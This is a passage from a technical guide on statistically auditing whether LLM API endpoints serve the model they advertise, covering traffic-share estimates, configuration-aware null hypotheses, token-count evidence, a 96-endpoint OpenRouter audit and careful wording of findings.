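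### Estimating how much traffic goes to a substitute

After a failed check, the auditor may want to know what fraction of requests the substitute answered. Miao and colleagues estimate this with a mixture likelihood. For a candidate substitute with answer probabilities s, they calculate

log-likelihood = Σ (number of times the answer appeared) × log[(1 − π)p + πs],

summing over all the answers to all the probes. A program finds the best π between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then chooses the candidate with the highest result.

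If the 70–30 probe is the only one used and the substitute is known to answer 50–50, 62 A's in 100 answers give an estimate of π = 0.4, because 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. This estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 0.24. The same count would also fit a substitute that always answers B and receives 11 percent of requests. Several probes reduce this ambiguity, because a wrong candidate would have to fit all of them with the same π.

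In simulations with five probes and a true fraction of one half, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.061 with 50 answers per probe, 0.030 with 200, and below 0.02 with 500. Quadrupling the sample halves the error, as usual for sampling noise. These simulations have the same limits as the ones for identifying the substitute, so errors on real endpoints will probably be larger.

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, uses the share f of responses that pass the cutoff. If the claimed model's responses pass it at a rate a and the substitute's at a rate q, then

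π ≈ (f − a)/(q − a).

For example, if a is 5 percent, q is 65 percent and f is 23 percent, the estimate is 30 percent. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, setting q to 100 percent gives a lower bound, here 19 percent.

With 80 requests per audit and 17 commercial models, the average estimate for a pair of models was typically within 4 percentage points of the true fraction. A single audit is less precise. In three live tests with known substitutes and a true fraction of 30 percent, the estimates were 26, 30 and 43 percent. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92 to 93 percent of the time, so they were slightly too narrow.

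When the substitute is unknown, Fang and colleagues calculate the fraction for each candidate and report the lowest and highest results. This range covers uncertainty about which candidate is answering but not sampling error. To detect partial substitution, they send every batch of questions twice. In simulations built from stored responses, this method reached 95 percent power once a budget model answered 15 to 34 percent of requests, or a model of the same class answered 22 to 55 percent.

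All of these estimates describe only the audited requests, unless the provider routes other traffic in the same way.

### How difficulty varies with the substitute

The table below gives one measured result for each kind of substitute under two levels of access. The Model Equality Testing results are for full substitution. The first three *API-TAIL* results are for 10 percent substitution in 200 short responses, and the last is for endpoints that served 4-bit weights on every request.

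| Substitute | Text and trusted responses: Model Equality Testing | Text and public weights: *API-TAIL* |
|---|---|---|
| Another family | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 75% | 83% |
| Previous release | 76% | 33% |
| Quantized copy | 77% | At most 1.3% |

The columns don't show which method is better, because the substitution rates and models differ. The 77 percent also includes watermarked copies and comes from comparing tokens instead of characters. Power was much lower in later tests on smaller models.

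The 1.3 percent is low because *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate 4-bit weights. On long Gemma responses, it still flagged an endpoint in 13.5 percent of audits when 4-bit weights were the only known difference from an ordinary honest endpoint.

How hard a substitution is to detect can also depend on which of the two models the provider claims to serve. Fang and colleagues' test missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the substitute came from a higher price tier than the claimed model, but none of the others. In ten of the 13, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano. A stronger model can match many of a weaker model's correct answers to questions near the weaker model's limits, but a weaker model can't match a stronger one's in the same way. The set of questions for GPT-4.1-nano was also small, and the model often gave different answers when asked again, so the test had to tolerate more mismatches.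 These misses matter little for catching a provider that wants to save money, since it would substitute a cheaper model.

### Which errors more samples can reduce

Collecting more answers from the suspect endpoint reduces the random error in its frequencies, and collecting more trusted answers does the same for the reference. If a surrogate shows only a small gap between two models, the auditor can compensate with a larger sample. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many responses if their spread stays the same.

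No sample is large enough if the gap is exactly zero, as with the surrogate that can't tell "green" from "red", or if a classifier does no better than chance on quantized copies. If the reference doesn't match an honest provider's settings, a larger sample makes a false alarm more likely.

A pilot at several sample sizes can help the auditor tell these cases apart. In *API-TAIL*, power rose from 41 percent with 100 requests to 93 percent with 400 when another provider's copy of the previous Qwen release produced 10 percent of the long responses. It stayed near zero when the copy was on the developer's own platform. More requests are worth paying for in the first case, but in the second the auditor needs different prompts, a different score or more access, such as the provider's random seeds.

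## Deciding what a failed check means

A failed check shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference by more than chance would explain, but not why they differ. The provider may have substituted another model, or may be serving the claimed model with a hidden system prompt, with reasoning switched off or with a penalty on repeated words. It may also use a different chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message starts and ends. The serving software can also cause a difference. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five serving programs on five open-weight models, and *API-TAIL* cites it as evidence that the program can change a model's outputs when the weights and sampling settings stay the same.

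### One reference or a list of settings

Many tests compare the endpoint with the claimed model under a single configuration, c₀. If Q is the distribution that the endpoint serves, the null hypothesis is

H₀: Q = P(c₀).

An honest provider that uses a different configuration can fail such a test. A composite null instead covers a whole list C of legitimate configurations:

H₀: Q = P(c) for at least one c in C.

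The auditor collects reference answers under every configuration on the list, compares the endpoint's answers with each set, and keeps the largest p-value. They flag the endpoint only if every comparison fails. If the honest provider's configuration is on the list, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, because the comparison with that configuration fails at most 5 percent of the time.

Suppose temperatures of 1 and 0.5 are both legitimate for the model in the colour example. An endpoint that answers "blue" 78 times, "green" 20 times and "red" twice doesn't fit a temperature of 1 (p ≈ 0.0005), but it fits 0.5 (p ≈ 0.99), so it passes. The substitute that swaps "green" and "red" would typically answer "blue" 60 times, "green" 10 times and "red" 30 times, which fits neither temperature.

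Lu and colleagues tested coding agents running on Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Their test wrongly flagged 68.6 percent of honest audits when they compared the agents only with the default configuration, and 1.4 percent when they used all nine. Across six setups with open-weight models, collecting four times as much evidence raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7 to 37.0 percent when they compared against a single configuration. The rate never exceeded 3.9 percent when they used the full list of configurations.

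Accepting larger differences from the default is a poor alternative. In the same study, three honest configurations differed more from the default than three altered copies of the model did, so a tolerance wide enough for the honest configurations also let all three copies pass.

The auditor has to decide what belongs on the list of permitted configurations, and reasonable people will disagree. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen's official 4-bit version as a substitute, whereas *API-TAIL* treats 4-bit weights as legitimate. The provider's contract and documentation are the best guides, and the auditor should settle the list before seeing any results. When the auditor runs several tests, a single configuration has to fit all the results. If one test's results fit only with reasoning on and another's only with reasoning off, the endpoint doesn't match any permitted configuration.

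### What a hidden prompt does to a test

*AgentProv* isolates the effect of a system prompt by comparing each of five small open-weight models with and without a system message. It kept the weights, sampling settings and template fixed, so every flag was a false alarm. The table shows how many of the five models each test flagged.

| Added system message | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | LLMmap (adapted) | Tool-choice test |
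|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of all 15 cases | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

With error rates this high, a flag is weak evidence of substitution. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints use a substitute and Model Equality Testing catches all ten. If the other 90 endpoints all add prompts like these, the test will also flag about 60 of them, so only about one flag in seven will be right.

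In the paper's own tool-choice test, the auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as four ways to create a calendar event, and counts how often it picks each one. A full audit runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and costs less than a dollar. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. A short system prompt rarely changes which tool a model picks, but a longer one written for an agent framework caused false alarms for two of six models.

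The researchers also tried three of the tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints. Seven endpoints passed the tool-choice test, two passed the rank test and one passed Model Equality Testing. Token counts suggested a hidden prompt at five of the nine, and Model Equality Testing flagged all five. But it also flagged three of the other four, so hidden prompts can't explain every failure. Nobody outside the providers knows what these endpoints were running.

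Audits that count short answers can also fail because the model's configuration changed. Miao and colleagues applied 26 configuration changes to four models and ran 100 audits for each combination they tested. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of audits, but some of these changes made the other three models fail often. When a system prompt asked for direct answers, lowercase, JSON or a uniform choice, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the largest changes, which included personas and long added context. The effect depends so much on the model that an auditor can't assume a change that looks small won't cause failures.

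A search for the nearest known model is less affected by prompts. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh tested 14 models against profiles of 94. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. With 31 questions asked twice each, accuracy was 98 percent without a prompt, 89 percent with the assistant prompt and 86 percent with the Ava prompt. Asking each question four times raised accuracy to 94 percent with the assistant prompt and 91 percent with the Ava prompt.

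### Long conversations

Earlier messages can change a model's answers as much as a hidden prompt does. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked nine models for random numbers in new conversations and several turns into existing ones. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of new conversations, the test flagged every long conversation with Gemma 3 27B, 53 percent with MiniMax M3, 34 percent with Claude Haiku 5.5, 28 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 24 percent with Qwen3-32B, even though all of these endpoints were honest. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94 percent of new conversations and 7 in 77 percent of long ones. Model Equality Testing did worse, flagging each of the nine honest models in 55 to 100 percent of repetitions.

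Tian's remedy is to collect fresh reference answers to the same conversation:

1. At an ordinary turn, the auditor sends the full conversation so far to a trusted endpoint four times, with the same settings as the suspect endpoint.
2. A classifier scores the suspect's reply and the four trusted replies for how closely they resemble the claimed model's writing.
3. The auditor converts the suspect's place among the five into a p-value, u. A reply in last place gets a random value between 0 and 0.2, one in fourth place gets a value between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on.
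4. After four turns, the auditor adds up −2 log u and flags the endpoint if the total is above 15.5.

Coming last on one turn is weak evidence, because an honest reply does so one time in five. Four turns with a u of 0.1 each give a total of 18.4, enough for a flag. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, this method flagged 5.6 percent of 160 honest conversations and 81 percent of conversations in which another model had written the audited replies. The 16 reference requests cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

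The auditor should collect the references at the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and the method flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. The sample is small, and that run also used a different reasoning setting, so the delay may not be the only cause.

### An audit of 96 endpoints

Parikh's audit in *Forty Questions* shows how an auditor can investigate failures one by one. In October 2026, Parikh sent 96 one-word questions, four times each, to 104 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models. Eight endpoints returned no data or were listed as a model that Parikh had no profile for, which left 96 endpoints for 13 models. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

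Each endpoint went through two checks. The first used Parikh's likelihood score to find the nearest of the 94 known models, and 92 endpoints matched their advertised model. The second was a peer test that compared each endpoint's answers with those of other providers selling the same model, using the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over all questions and a permutation test.

The peer test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four that had failed the first check. The other 18 were still closest to the claimed model. Reasoning settings probably explain some of these flags. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every request, three never did and one did on 38 percent of requests.

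A peer test can also flag an endpoint because its peers are unusual. OpenRouter had three endpoints for Llama 4 Maverick, and the peer test flagged all of them. Two matched Maverick closely, but Parikh compared them with a pool that included answers from the third, which was the clearest mismatch in the audit.

The stored profiles had a similar weakness. Parikh had built them through OpenRouter's default routing, so they could contain answers from the endpoints under suspicion. To check, Parikh rebuilt the profiles from other providers' answers on the day of the audit. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that could be rescored still matched.

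### Correcting for many tests

Parikh ran the peer test on 95 endpoints, because one of the 96 had no peers, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the number of tests. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

q = p × number of tests / rank,

giving tied p-values the highest of their ranks. If a larger p-value produces a smaller q, the smaller q replaces it. The auditor then flags every endpoint with a q below 0.05.

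With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Fifteen endpoints have a q of 0.006, which is what the formula gives if all 15 reached that minimum (0.001 × 95 / 15). The last of the 22 flags, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, has a q of 0.048, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011.

This method keeps the expected share of false flags at or below 5 percent, so about one of the 22 could be due to chance. That is reasonable for deciding which endpoints to investigate. Before publicly naming a provider, an auditor may prefer the stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false flag to 5 percent. It requires a p-value below 0.05 / 95, or about 0.0005. A test with 1,000 permutations cannot produce a p-value that low, so the auditor would need at least 1,900.

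The auditor has to count every endpoint, model and day they tested, not only the ones that were flagged. Neither correction protects an honest provider whose settings differ from the reference, because that difference is not due to chance.

### What billed tokens reveal

Providers usually charge for all the text a model reads, including any hidden prompt. An auditor can send identical messages to the suspect endpoint and a reference endpoint and compare the billed input tokens. If the suspect endpoint's count is higher by the same amount for short and long messages, the provider has probably added a fixed block of text. If the difference varies with the message, the suspect endpoint may be using a different tokenizer, and so perhaps a different model.

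For an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate the expected token count with the public tokenizer and official chat template. *AgentProv* did this for 75 OpenRouter endpoints, and 44 percent did not match the official template. Nine endpoints each had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens.

A surplus of input tokens alone is poor evidence of substitution. Of the 19 endpoints in Parikh's audit with higher counts than their peers, 15 matched the claimed model. Even models sold by their own developers can come with a lot of added text. The same one-line question counted as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Parikh sent both requests through OpenRouter and couldn't tell whether OpenRouter or the developer had added the text.

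A normal token count doesn't rule out added text. Five models in *Forty Questions* knew the current date although their token counts were too low to include it. The surpluses of 4,200 to 60,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues found at five relays don't prove that the relays added text, because the provider controls the number it reports.

### The four mismatches

Four days after the audit, Parikh reran all the questions on the four endpoints that hadn't matched, first without a system prompt and then with "You are a helpful assistant." On many systems, a customer's system prompt replaces the provider's default, so the second run can show whether a hidden default caused the mismatch. The surplus in the table is how many more input tokens were billed than for the endpoint's peers.

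| Claimed model | Nearest model in the audit | Later day | With Parikh's system prompt | Surplus without and with that prompt | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | 3 and 4 | Substitution |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | 19 and 1 | Probably a setting |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral Small 2603 | 12 and 12 | Unresolved |
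| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 79 and 79 | Unresolved |

The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint was the clearest case. Its answers matched Gemma 4 in all three runs, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models each time. Parikh then sent three more messages. This endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for them, the same as Gemma 4's own providers, while other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden prompt would have added the same number of tokens to each message, but the differences were 5, 3 and 3. Two of three replies also named Gemma 4 as the model, which is weak evidence alone but consistent with the answers and token counts.

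The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by October 20 it no longer listed the endpoint. There is strong evidence that the endpoint served Gemma 4, but it doesn't show whether this was deliberate.

The Kimi K2.5 endpoint matched the model's predecessor, Kimi K2, in every run. The 19-token surplus almost disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt, so the provider had probably been using a default prompt. The endpoint still matched Kimi K2, so the default prompt wasn't the cause. The endpoint never reasoned, while its peers reasoned on every request. When Parikh switched reasoning off at the peers, all three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The simplest explanation is that the endpoint served Kimi K2.5 without reasoning, but it could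 have served Kimi K2, since the test can't distinguish the two. In either case, a customer who paid for a reasoning model would have grounds to complain.

Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 was closest to a newer Mistral model, Small 2603, in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer release under the old name. Or it may have been serving the right model with 12 tokens of added text, which stayed in place when Parikh supplied a system prompt. Token counts couldn't settle the question because the two releases share a tokenizer and template. This is awkward for auditors because they usually treat the developer's own endpoint as the trusted reference.

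The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint nearly matched its claimed model in the audit. The claimed model's average score per question was only 0.25 nats below that of the nearest model, compared with a gap of 7.0 for the Maverick endpoint. The nearest model also changed from Qwen to Grok between runs, so neither is a credible identification. The endpoint's token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed surplus of 79 tokens. Two other providers had the same surplus and still matched the claimed model, which suggests that added text didn't cause the mismatch. The endpoint also used 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning on simple questions about the date and its instructions, while one of those two providers used 42 to 485. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint wasn't running the claimed weights, but it doesn't identify another model.

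### A follow-up procedure

The steps below start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out. An auditor can stop as soon as a permitted setting explains the difference.

1. Save the replies, times, settings and billed token counts. Repeat the test on another day, with fresh references collected at the same time.
2. Check the reference. Collect it from a named provider, make sure it contains none of the suspect's answers, and use the same conversation history for both endpoints.
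3. Send several messages of different lengths and compare the billed input tokens with those of a trusted copy or of several peers.
4. Send the same short system prompt to the suspect and the reference, and see whether the difference or the token surplus disappears.
5. Compare how much the two endpoints reason. If they differ, test the reference again with reasoning on and off.
6. Test the remaining settings on the list, including temperature, penalties and any prompt that the provider has disclosed.
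7. If no permitted setting fits, look for the nearest other model. Treat the result as a lead until a different kind of evidence supports it, such as that model's token counts.
8. Send the findings to the provider and include its reply in any report.

For a relay selling a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's endpoint in steps 2 to 6. There may be no independent peers to compare it with.

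### Wording the result

A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean there is a 1 percent chance that the provider is honest. A report should therefore describe the difference first and name a cause only if the follow-up supports one. As Wu and colleagues point out, even a confirmed difference doesn't prove a breach of the terms of service, because the customer may have agreed to a wrapper or a fallback model.

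| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One failed test | "On this date, the endpoint's answers to these questions differed from the reference's by more than we would expect from chance." |
| The difference remains after a repeat test with matched settings | "The difference remained when we used the same system prompt and reasoning setting. We do not know the cause." |
| A setting reproduces the difference | "The answers are consistent with the claimed model running without reasoning. They are also consistent with its predecessor." |
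| Several kinds of evidence point to one other model | "The answers and token counts match model B, not the advertised model A. We do not know why the provider served it." |
| No difference found | "We found no difference. In trials, this test detected full replacement by model B 90 percent of the time." |

The report should also give the number of endpoints tested, the correction used and the settings the auditor treated as legitimate. Words such as "fake" or "fraud" describe intent, which none of these tests measures.

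### What a passed check leaves open

A pass is evidence only against substitutes that the test would probably have caught. The tool-choice test in *AgentProv* passed both mixtures the researchers tried in which the genuine model answered half the requests. Parikh's identification method is of little use for detecting quantization, since all four endpoints that openly sold GLM-4.7 with 4-bit weights still matched GLM-4.7.

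The result also applies only to the requests and dates in the audit. Some of the relays that Wu and colleagues retested within three weeks had gained or lost a flag. Short questions may not represent long conversations or agent work, and a provider may treat customers in other regions differently.

Some problems don't depend on which model is answering. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, four relays returned tool calls, which are instructions to run outside software, even though the requests had disabled them. An auditor needs separate checks for tool permissions and billing. A relay can also store every conversation while returning answers identical to the official model's, so no test of the answers can detect the storage.
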